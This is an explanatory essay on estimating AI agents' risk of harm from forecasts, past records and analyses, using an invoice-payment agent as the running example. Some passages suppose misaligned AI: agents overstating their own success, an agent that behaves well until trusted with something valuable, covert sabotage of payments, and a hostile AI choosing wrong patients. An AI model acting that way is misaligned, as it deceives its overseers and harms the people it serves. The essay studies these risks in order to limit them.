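Even this trial measured skill rather than harm. In May and June 2026, the institute surveyed its panel about harm directly, but the answers can't be scored yet. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert gave a 62% chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70%. In 2022, by contrast, experts were more worried than superforecasters about a global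 catastrophe.

Americans reported almost $21 billion of losses from cyber-enabled crime to the FBI in 2025. For 2026, the median expert in this survey predicted $25 billion if AI progress through 2030 is slow and $31 billion if it is rapid. The FBI's figure for 2026 will allow a rough check of this forecast, but it will include crimes that had nothing to do with AI.

### The MIT survey of 272 experts

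MIT's 2026 study *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* produced far more alarming figures. In it, 272 experts judged 24 kinds of AI risk using the Delphi method, in which panellists revise their estimates after seeing a summary of the group's answers. For 18 of the 24, their average probability of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 was at least 10%. Examples of such outcomes were more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion of damage, and intangible harm on a civilisational scale, such as the collapse of democratic norms.

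These estimates can't be scored yet because the forecast period isn't over, and scoring them will be hard even when it is. They assume "business as usual", with no additional measures against AI risks, so new precautions could make a correct estimate look too high. (The experts also gave estimates for a world with cost-effective precautions, in which all 24 risks still had more than a 5% chance of catastrophe.) Someone would also have to decide whether democratic norms had collapsed and whether AI was the cause.

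The categories overlap too. A cyberattack by a powerful model could count under dangerous capabilities, under weapons and cyberattacks, and perhaps under competition between developers. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% if the risks were independent, but only 10% if they all described the same event. A period without a catastrophe would therefore prove little about the estimates, since the chance of one would be 15% in the first case and 90% in the second.

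The MIT figures look high compared with the institute's. The institute's panel gave a one-in-four chance that a major AI-driven event, if one happens by 2050, will happen by 2031. Multiplying that by the experts' 62% chance of such an event by 2050 gives roughly 16% by 2031. That figure covers all AI causes together, and an event with 50 deaths would count. The MIT experts gave at least 10% to each of 18 risks, most of which had a threshold of a million deaths or the same $100 billion.

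Part of the gap may come from the intangible harms, and part from using averages instead of medians. If nine experts in ten say 2% and the tenth says 85%, the average is about 10% and the median is 2%. The results also depend on who answers and how the questions are framed. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists both as weaknesses of expert surveys, along with anchoring. Although the 10% figures are good evidence that many informed people are worried, they give little reason to think the probability is 10% rather than 1%.

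### Panels of language models

Expert panels are slow as well as hard to check. A three-round Delphi study usually takes three or four months, and a developer may release a new model in that time. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) tried replacing the experts with language models, each playing a different specialist, such as a malware analyst or a compliance officer.

Researchers tested how well panels of five simulated experts could predict the success rates of AI agents on three benchmarks of hacking skill. They hid one agent's success rate and asked a panel to estimate it from the other agents' results and descriptions of the agents and tasks. When GPT-5.1 or Claude Opus 4.1 played the experts, the average error was 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points. Using the average of the other agents' success rates as the estimate gave errors of 12 to 20 points.

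The panels' accuracy depended mostly on knowing which agents they were judging. The correlation between estimates and results on the Cybench benchmark was 0.97 with full information, but −0.22 when Lorenz and Fritz hid all the names. A panel may therefore do worse with an agent its members have never heard of.

On CyberGym, the panel's largest error was on a hidden agent that outperformed every agent the panel had seen. In most of the tests, the panel could see results from agents both stronger and weaker than the hidden one, and perhaps from newer ones too. A principal often wants to know about an agent that is better than its predecessors, so the largest error matters more than the small average error suggests.

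The panels' estimates of their own uncertainty were also poor. Their plausible ranges contained the true figure only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark. Discussion made the panel look too certain. In an exercise on ransomware, estimates from specialists played by the same model differed by 2.4 points at first and by 0.5 after they saw a summary of each other's views. When different models played the same specialist, the difference only fell from 4.8 points to 4.4. A principal who uses such a panel would learn more from running it on several models than from adding specialists.

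The Forecasting Research Institute reported in July 2026 that AI models had matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, its test of general forecasting questions. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) points out that on questions where forecasters saw a prediction market's price, none of the 527 human and AI forecasters tested had clearly beaten that price. A model can do well on such questions by copying the market, but it can't do this for one firm's invoice agent because no such market exists. *FutureEval Spring Results* describes a separate contest in spring 2026 in which a team of ten professional forecasters beat the best bots.

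### Agents judging their own work

A principal could also ask the agent how likely it is to succeed. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 100 difficult coding tasks. After an agent finished a task, a second agent running the same model reviewed the code and estimated the chance that it was correct.

| Model | Average estimate of success | Actual success | Actual failures compared with estimate |
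|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 3.4 times as many |
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 73% | 35% | 2.4 times as many |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 1.9 times as many |

Asking earlier didn't solve the problem. Gemini's estimates averaged 99% before any work began. Claude became much less confident as it worked, but its confidence fell slightly more on the tasks it went on to complete than on those it failed. Before the work started, all three models made the same prediction, success or failure, on 87% of tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

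Telling the reviewer to look for bugs before giving an estimate reduced overconfidence by up to 15 percentage points, though every model remained overconfident. In one case, a reviewer without this instruction gave an 85% chance of success to a change that added a missing data field. The bug-hunting reviewer found that another part of the program would still leave the field out and gave the change, which ultimately failed, a 25% chance.

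### What carries over to estimates of harm

Both studies of AI models measured success at tasks, not harm, and both dealt with common outcomes. An average error of five percentage points is small when the true rate is 40%. But if an invoice agent does harm once in 100,000 payments, an estimate that is five points too high would be about 5,000 times the true rate.

In a direct analysis, a panel of models is most useful for estimating the frequent steps, such as how often an agent will misread a certain kind of invoice, provided the panel has results from similar agents. The principal should treat the panel's stated range as too narrow until they have checked it against known cases. For an agent more capable than any on record, the panel's estimate is an extrapolation, as a human expert's would be.

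The overconfidence result applies best to work that an agent has to check itself. If a firm sends a human only the payments in which its agent has low confidence, it relies on the agent being less confident about the wrong ones. GPT's reviewer could barely distinguish correct code from incorrect code. Given one piece of each, it would have rated the correct one higher about 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

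With data on enough outcomes, a principal can correct the average error in an agent's estimates. When Kaddour and colleagues statistically adjusted GPT's estimates to fit its results, the calibration error fell from 42 percentage points to 1. But because the original estimates barely distinguished tasks that would fail from tasks that would succeed, the adjusted ones must mostly lie near the base rate, which is the model's overall success rate of 35%.

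## How should the two views be combined, and what if neither can be trusted?

A principal often has both a record from older agents and some tests or analysis of the new one, and the two rarely support the same estimate. Simple formulas can combine the estimates, but each formula needs a weight, which the principal must choose largely by judgement.

### Discounting the old model's record

Suppose an agent's previous model did harm 20 times in a million tasks, and the new model has done harm once in 5,000 tests. The estimated rate of harm is 1 in 50,000 from the old record and 1 in 5,000 from the tests. The test estimate is very uncertain because it rests on a single harm, but the old record may not apply because it comes from a different model.

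A power prior is a compromise between the two. The analyst counts each old task as a fraction *a* of a new one. Pawel, Aust and Held (2022), in *Normalized power priors always discount historical data*, describe *a* = 1 as completely trusting the old data and *a* = 0 as completely ignoring them. With the Jeffreys prior, which adds half a harm and half a harmless task, the estimated rate is

(20*a* + 1 + 0.5) / (1,000,000*a* + 5,000 + 1)

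| Weight on the old record | Old tasks, after discounting | Estimated rate of harm | Roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,000,000 | 0.002% | 1 in 47,000 |
| 10% | 100,000 | 0.003% | 1 in 30,000 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 0.011% | 1 in 8,800 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.030% | 1 in 3,300 |

The last estimate is 14 times the first. Even at 10%, the old record counts for 20 times as many tasks as the tests, so it still largely determines the result.

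Reznik (2026), in *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss*, derives the weight that gives the best expected log score when predicting the new outcomes. For a single rate it is

*a* = 1 / (1 + 2*ND*)

where *N* is the number of old tasks and *D* measures how far apart the old and new rates are. If harms are rare, the old record contains *H* of them and the new rate is *k* times the old one, then *ND* is about *H*(*k* − 1 − ln *k*). With 20 old harms, the best weight is 7.5% if the new model is twice as dangerous, 1% if it is five times as dangerous and 0.4% if it is ten times as dangerous.

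Lengthening the old record doesn't solve this problem. If the new model is five times as dangerous, the old tasks are worth at most about 10,500 new ones, whether there are a million or a billion. Reznik also shows that discounting the whole record is better than using a small part of it at full weight. Ten thousand old tasks picked at random would usually contain no harm, so the estimate would depend on luck.

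To use the formula, the principal must already know how much more dangerous the new model is, which is what they wanted to find out. The formula is still useful for turning a vague sense of similarity into a number. For example, a weight of 50% on the old record is too high for a principal who thinks the rates could easily differ fivefold. The weight needn't be exact, since doubling it from its best value adds only about 0.15 nats to the expected log score. But these weights are rough, because the derivation assumes plenty of data, and a 1% weight on a record of 20 harms leaves the equivalent of a fifth of a harm.

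Some statisticians use the data to set the weight. *Optimal Priors for the Discounting Parameter of the Normalized Power Prior* (Shen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2023) mentions a proposal to base it on a test of whether the two sets of data are compatible. In the example, such a test would find no clear conflict, because a model with the old rate would have about a 10% chance of causing harm at least once in 5,000 tests. But a model ten times as dangerous would have a 37% chance of causing no harm in that many tests, so agreement between the records would mostly reflect how few tests there were. Drug regulators face the same choice when a company wants to "borrow" data from earlier trials, a practice covered by the FDA's draft guidance *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drugs and Biologics* (2026).

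### Allowing for a flawed analysis

The other formula starts from a direct analysis. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a risk analysis gives the probability of harm only on the assumption that the analysis is sound. The full probability is

P(harm) = P(harm | sound) × P(sound) + P(harm | flawed) × P(flawed)

In one example, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of the catastrophe if it is flawed, the overall probability is about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure.

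They give no general rule for the chance of harm if the analysis is flawed. A principal can use the base rate there, because someone whose analysis has failed still knows what kind of system they have. Suppose the analysis gives 1 in a million, the base rate is 1 in 1,000, and the analysis is 95% likely to be sound. Then

0.95 × 0.000001 + 0.05 × 0.001 ≈ 0.00005

or about 1 in 20,000. Almost all of this comes from the second term. Refining the analysis until it gave 1 in a billion would lower the total by only 2%, while checking it until the principal was 99% sure would lower the total to about 1 in 91,000. Anthropic made an adjustment of this kind, without numbers, when it raised its risk rating in August 2026 because it had become less sure of its own arguments.

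The 95% could come from looking separately at an argument's theory, its model and its calculations, as Ord and colleagues suggest. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old failed on theory, because nobody yet knew about radioactive heating. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the physics but left an important reaction out of their model, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. For an invoice agent, the equivalents might be assuming that the agent makes only innocent mistakes, leaving a path to harm out of the fault tree, and making a spreadsheet error. If these have probabilities of 1%, 3% and 1%, the analysis is about 95% likely to be sound.

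Those three figures are guesses, though published error rates suggest their rough scale. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that 0.1% to 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They also cite audits that found errors in about 88% of spreadsheets. They consider 1 in 1,000 a reasonable estimate of the chance of a mistake in each simple calculation, and at that rate an analysis with 50 calculations would have about a 95% chance of containing no mistake. The method's own record on similar agents would be more relevant. One of OpenAI's 20 simulation forecasts for GPT-5.4 was wrong by a factor of 21, which would also suggest a 95% chance that the analysis is sound, but a single failure is too little evidence to rely on. A principal who uses any of these rates is taking an outside view of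 the analysis itself, and has to choose a reference class for it.

Doubt about an analysis that puts the risk at 1 in a million should raise the estimate, because nearly any other figure is higher. If the estimate is 10%, doubt may lower it as easily as raise it. But a flaw in the analysis doesn't always mean the risk is high. The safety argument for the RHIC particle collider contained a gap that nobody fixed until the machine had run for five years, and the corrected analysis still put the risk below one in a trillion a year. Using the base rate when the analysis is flawed may therefore be too pessimistic if most flaws are minor, or too optimistic if the analyst overlooked something that makes this agent worse than the others in its class.

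A second analysis helps if the two can't be wrong for the same reason. Two independent analyses, each with a 5% chance of being flawed, have a 0.25% chance of both being flawed, and the estimated probability of harm would fall from 1 in 20,000 to about 1 in 290,000. If both used error rates from the same logs, the estimate could fall much less.

### Merging the views more deeply

People who build models of AI risk have doubted that the inside and outside views can be deeply merged. The flawed-argument formula supports their doubt, since it averages the two views as rival answers. It doesn't help the principal use the causal detail in the analysis to interpret past cases, or use those cases to correct particular steps of the analysis. An analyst who took some inputs from the same records as the base rate would also count that evidence twice.

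For everyday harms, a principal can improve the estimate by sorting past cases by cause. Suppose four-fifths of the harmful payments behind the 1 in 1,000 base rate happened after somebody changed a supplier's bank details, and the new agent can't change bank details or pay an account that anyone has recently changed. The relevant base rate is then 1 in 5,000, and the combined estimate falls to about 1 in 91,000. Cross and Vesely's reduction for proven rocket parts follows the same logic. The method requires records that give causes and a control that works.

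The weights can also differ between types of harm. OpenAI's simulations were more accurate than the previous model's rate mostly where the rate changed substantially, so direct analysis should get more weight for an agent's new abilities than for its existing behavior. But a harm that has never happened has no past cases to sort, and the doubt about a deep merger of the two views remains.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's case against the estimates

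Averaging two estimates doesn't help if both are worthless. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that this is the case for estimates of the probability that AI causes human extinction. They say that a government owes people a justification when it restricts what they may do, for example by banning the open release of AI models, and that a probability nobody can justify doesn't provide one. They consider three ways to justify a probability and reject all three for extinction risk.

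Inductive estimates need a reference class. Car insurers have a good one, and Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that insurers' estimates might vary by 20% depending on the data they use, which is accurate enough for insurance. Political events are harder to classify. For extinction by AI, people have proposed classes such as extinct animals and the Industrial Revolution, but in Narayanan and Kapoor's view none of these shows whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. They accept that the difference between these cases is one of degree.

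Deductive estimates need a reliable theory. Astronomers have one for asteroid impacts. They have observed thousands of small impacts and know enough about how frequency depends on size to extrapolate to larger ones that nobody has seen. The main unknowns about AI concern technological progress and government, and no comparable theory exists for either.

That leaves subjective estimates, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures close to zero. Narayanan and Kapoor add that allowing for flaws in one's own model can't make an estimate reliable, because no model can give the probability that it is wrong. This objection applies to the 95% in the flawed-argument formula.

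A good track record doesn't settle whether a forecaster can be trusted on rare risks either. In one thought experiment, two forecasters know the true probability of every event, but one of them never gives a forecast below 1%. If they judge different sets of events, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, the log score would need about a hundred million forecasts to identify the better forecaster reliably. The thought experiment is meant to show that systematic overestimation of rare risks is undetectable.

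That conclusion is too strong for risks that recur. If both forecasters judged the same events, so that luck affected them equally, about 100,000 forecasts would be enough to compare them. Only about 1,000 of those, the ones for events with a probability below 1%, would contribute to the comparison. A firm that runs many agents could collect 1,000 forecasts of rare harms, but nobody can do this for extinction.

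### Replies to the critics

Molly Hickman (2024), who worked for the forecasting platform Metaculus, replied in *a case for nuanced risk assessment*. She argued that people interpret words such as "unlikely" very differently, and that the critics rely on their own estimates when they write that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. She also thought changes in a forecast were informative. For example, Metaculus's estimate of the probability that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on 11 February 2022, 13 days before the invasion, while some commentators were still predicting that Russia wouldn't invade.

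The Ukraine forecast is weak support for estimates of extinction, since it concerned a familiar kind of event whose outcome was soon known. Her best argument for using numbers may be one she didn't intend. She imagined a person who puts the risk from AI at 1 in a million, gives a 1% chance to a huge AI-enabled cyberattack, and would raise the risk to 1 in 1,000 if it happened. These figures are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of moving to 1 in 1,000 already contributes 1 in 100,000, so the person's present estimate should be at least ten times higher than the one they gave. Nobody could have spotted the inconsistency if the person had said "very unlikely" instead of giving numbers.

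*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies more generally that the engineers who warned against launching Challenger had no large trials to draw on, and that risk managers routinely work with imprecise and disputed probabilities from expert judgement. It adds that nobody can avoid choosing when doing nothing is one of the options. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would help even if the risk is negligible, and a reader of their essay asked whether policies shouldn't also help if the risk is high.

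These replies show that numbers are useful for stating a view and finding errors in it, but not that 3% is a better estimate of extinction risk than 0.03%, and Narayanan and Kapoor are right on that narrower point.

### How much of this applies to everyday harms

Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to companies using forecasts for their own decisions, and most of their argument weakens as outcomes accumulate. For example, misread invoices have a reference class, the principal can measure the steps that lead to a wrong payment, and a forecaster's errors show up within months.

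The weight on the analysis also stops being a pure guess. In the earlier case, the analysis gives 1 in a million and has a 5% chance of being flawed, in which case the true rate is 1 in 1,000. If the agent then runs 5,000 tasks and causes harm in one, the chance that the analysis is flawed rises from 5% to 26%, and the estimate rises from 1 in 20,000 to about 1 in 3,800. If it causes no harm in those tasks, the chance of a flaw falls to about 0.04% and the estimate to about 1 in 740,000.

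The second result looks better than it is, because the calculation assumes the analysis can be wrong in only one way. If a flawed analysis meant a true rate of 1 in 10,000, the clean record would lower the chance of a flaw only from 5% to 3%. If the analysis missed that the agent behaves well only until it gains access to something valuable, 5,000 clean tasks without that access would leave the chance of a flaw at 5%. The critics' argument therefore applies to some harms an ordinary office agent could cause, such as covert sabotage of the payment system, as well as to human extinction.

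### Ranges, belief and plausibility

A principal who can't defend a single probability can use a range instead, an approach known as imprecise probability. The power-prior estimates ran from 0.002% to 0.03%. If the agent makes 73,000 payments a year and each harm loses $8,400, the expected annual cost of harm is between $13,000 and $184,000. If the agent saves $200,000 a year, delegating produces an expected net gain across the whole range, so the principal doesn't need to decide how much weight to give the old record. If it saves $100,000, the expected result lies between a gain of $87,000 and a loss of $84,000, and the principal needs a rule for choosing. One such rule takes a weighted average of the best and worst cases. Here it favours delegating only if the principal puts no more than about half the weight on the worst case.

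*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, recommends tools that separate ignorance from randomness. For example, a die might have one side with a star, two blank sides, and three sides that nobody has seen. The "belief" that it will land on a star is 1/6, the share of sides known to have one. The "plausibility" is 4/6, the share that could have one. Someone who judged only by the visible sides would estimate the probability as 1/3. The gap between belief and plausibility measures ignorance, and it disappears once someone has seen every side.

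A single probability doesn't show this gap. According to Lohn, an expert who gives a 25% chance of catastrophe may have strong evidence on both sides (belief 0.25, plausibility 0.25) or almost none on either (belief 0.001, plausibility 0.997). He advises policymakers to keep asking for the probability, but also to ask how strong the evidence is that the harm will happen and that it won't. These are good questions for a principal to ask an agent's developer, because "We found no sign of sabotage" might mean that thorough tests ruled it out or that nobody had a test capable of finding it.

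Lohn's arithmetic is less convincing than the questions. Suppose two independent experts are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. If the rest of each expert's view is ignorance, their combined belief is 32%. If the rest is belief that no catastrophe will occur, the combined figure is 3% or 4%, depending on which of two standard rules the analyst uses for conflicting evidence. Lohn's formula for turning belief into probability also fails when evidence is scarce, since someone who had seen only one side of the die, a star, would get a 100% probability of rolling a star. He acknowledges that different rules can give strange and varied results, and that experts may find belief no easier to estimate than probability. For risks with plenty of data, such as cyber intrusions, he thinks ordinary probability is often appropriate.

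### Conservative bounds

In conservative Bayesian inference, analysts state only the prior beliefs they can defend, such as 80% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000. They then consider every prior that fits those beliefs and report only the most conservative result instead of a range, as *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) explains.

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) applies this to a driverless car that has a winter record and is about to drive in summer. The example assumes 80% confidence, for each season, that the car fails in fewer than 1 in 10,000 driving scenarios, and 90% confidence that summer is no worse than winter. After 200 summer scenarios without a failure, the car's assessor can be at least 84.4% confident that its summer failure rate is below 1 in 1,000.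 Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises this to 89.9%. Those winter scenarios increase confidence as much as about 120 summer ones would, and further winter driving adds less and less.

The bound holds only if the stated beliefs are right. The researchers support the 90% figure by noting that adverse conditions make up 14% of winter scenarios and 9% of summer ones. These percentages make the belief reasonable but don't determine the exact figure. The researchers also keep the car's software the same, whereas a principal who replaces the model or gives it new permissions may have no good reason to be 90% confident that the change makes nothing worse.

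Worst-case figures suit a decision about whether an agent is safe enough, but like the rule of three they overstate expected cost.

### Delegating to an AI that may be hostile

*Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2026) uses no probability of misalignment. In its model, a designer must decide which patients receive a treatment. Treating a patient is worth +1 if the treatment helps and −1 if it doesn't, and leaving a patient untreated is worth 0. The designer knows what share of each group the treatment would help, and an AI can use further data to choose individuals. The AI either shares the designer's aim or has the opposite one. The designer ranks plans by a weighted average of their best and worst results.

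Suppose a treatment would help 4 in 9 patients in a group, and a cautious designer puts 5/8 of the weight on the worst case. If the AI may use any data and must treat 4/9 of the group, a friendly AI picks exactly the right patients and scores +4/9 per person, while a hostile one picks only the wrong patients and scores −4/9. The weighted average is −1/9, which is worse than the score of 0 for treating nobody.

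This changes if the designer withholds enough detail that the AI can't identify any patients with less than a 1/3 chance of benefiting, and has it treat only 1/6 of the group. A friendly AI can still score +1/6, but a hostile one can do no worse than −1/18. The weighted average is now +1/36, so delegating is better than treating nobody.

Fudenberg and Liang prove that limiting the number treated can't by itself improve the trade-off between possible gain and possible loss. If the AI's data are unrestricted, each unit of possible gain comes with a unit of possible loss. For an invoice agent, this suggests capping the number of disputed invoices it may pay would reduce the damage and the benefit together, while restricting what it can see might reduce the damage more. When an action usually does harm, they would give the AI data that clearly identify the good cases but limit data that identify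 the bad ones. When the action usually helps, they would do the reverse.

They also find that a designer should rely on the AI first where the known facts leave the decision almost balanced. With three age groups that benefit at rates of 44%, 70% and 10%, a designer who grows more cautious stops relying on the AI for the 10% group first and the 44% group last. The decision is balanced at 50% here because a success gains as much as a failure loses. If a wrong payment lost nine times as much as a right one gained, the decision would be balanced at 90%.

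In practice, a principal would struggle to be sure how much a capable AI can infer from an invoice and its attachments. The hostile AI in Fudenberg and Liang's model can only choose the wrong patients, so the theorem doesn't cover an agent that breaks into another system. The designer in the model also decides only once. Most principals can learn something about the AI from early delegation, a case Fudenberg and Liang leave for future work.

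### Starting small and widening permissions

Aircraft regulators in effect already work in stages. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) notes that a successful type of aircraft may make 100 million flights or more, while flight tests before certification might provide only about 1,000. The tests can't justify confidence in the whole lifetime, but together with other evidence about the software, they may justify confidence in a small fleet over the first six months. Those months then help to justify the next six with a larger fleet. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) proposes managing the rollout of driverless cars in a similar way, keeping the risk at each stage within an acceptable level.

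A principal can do this with a payment limit. Suppose the invoice agent makes 6,000 payments a month and the principal will accept an expected loss of up to $3,000 a month. Before the agent handles any money, it completes 3,000 tests through a dummy payment portal. Each month, the principal sets the limit at the largest payment that keeps the expected loss, calculated from the rule-of-three upper bound, within that amount.

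| Tasks without harm so far | Upper bound on the rate of harm | Limit per payment for the next month |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 (tests only) | 1 in 1,000 | $500 |
| 9,000 | 1 in 3,000 | $1,500 |
| 15,000 | 1 in 5,000 | $2,500 |
| 21,000 | 1 in 7,000 | $3,500 |

Clerks pay anything above the limit. If the agent did no harm, its limit would reach $8,400 after about eight months of real payments. If it had done harm once in the first 15,000 tasks, the upper bound would be about 1 in 3,200 and the limit would be about $1,600 instead of $2,500.

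The schedule assumes that large payments are no riskier than small ones, which is doubtful because fraudsters prefer large ones. If the principal gave small payments only 12% weight when judging larger ones, much as in the driverless-car example, 15,000 clean tasks would count as 1,800 and support a limit of $300. The principal would do better to let the agent prepare larger payments while a clerk releases them, and to build up a separate record for them. A model update also makes the old record less relevant, and the principal can use the power prior to carry over part of that evidence. The principal also has to wait before calling a month clean, since a supplier may take weeks to complain about a missing payment.

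Tests and analysis have to justify the first stage, because no operating record exists yet. A good record in later stages can't rule out that the agent will behave well only until its limit is high enough to be worth abusing. The principal therefore needs some limits that stay in place however good the record is, such as requiring a person to approve any change to a supplier's bank details.
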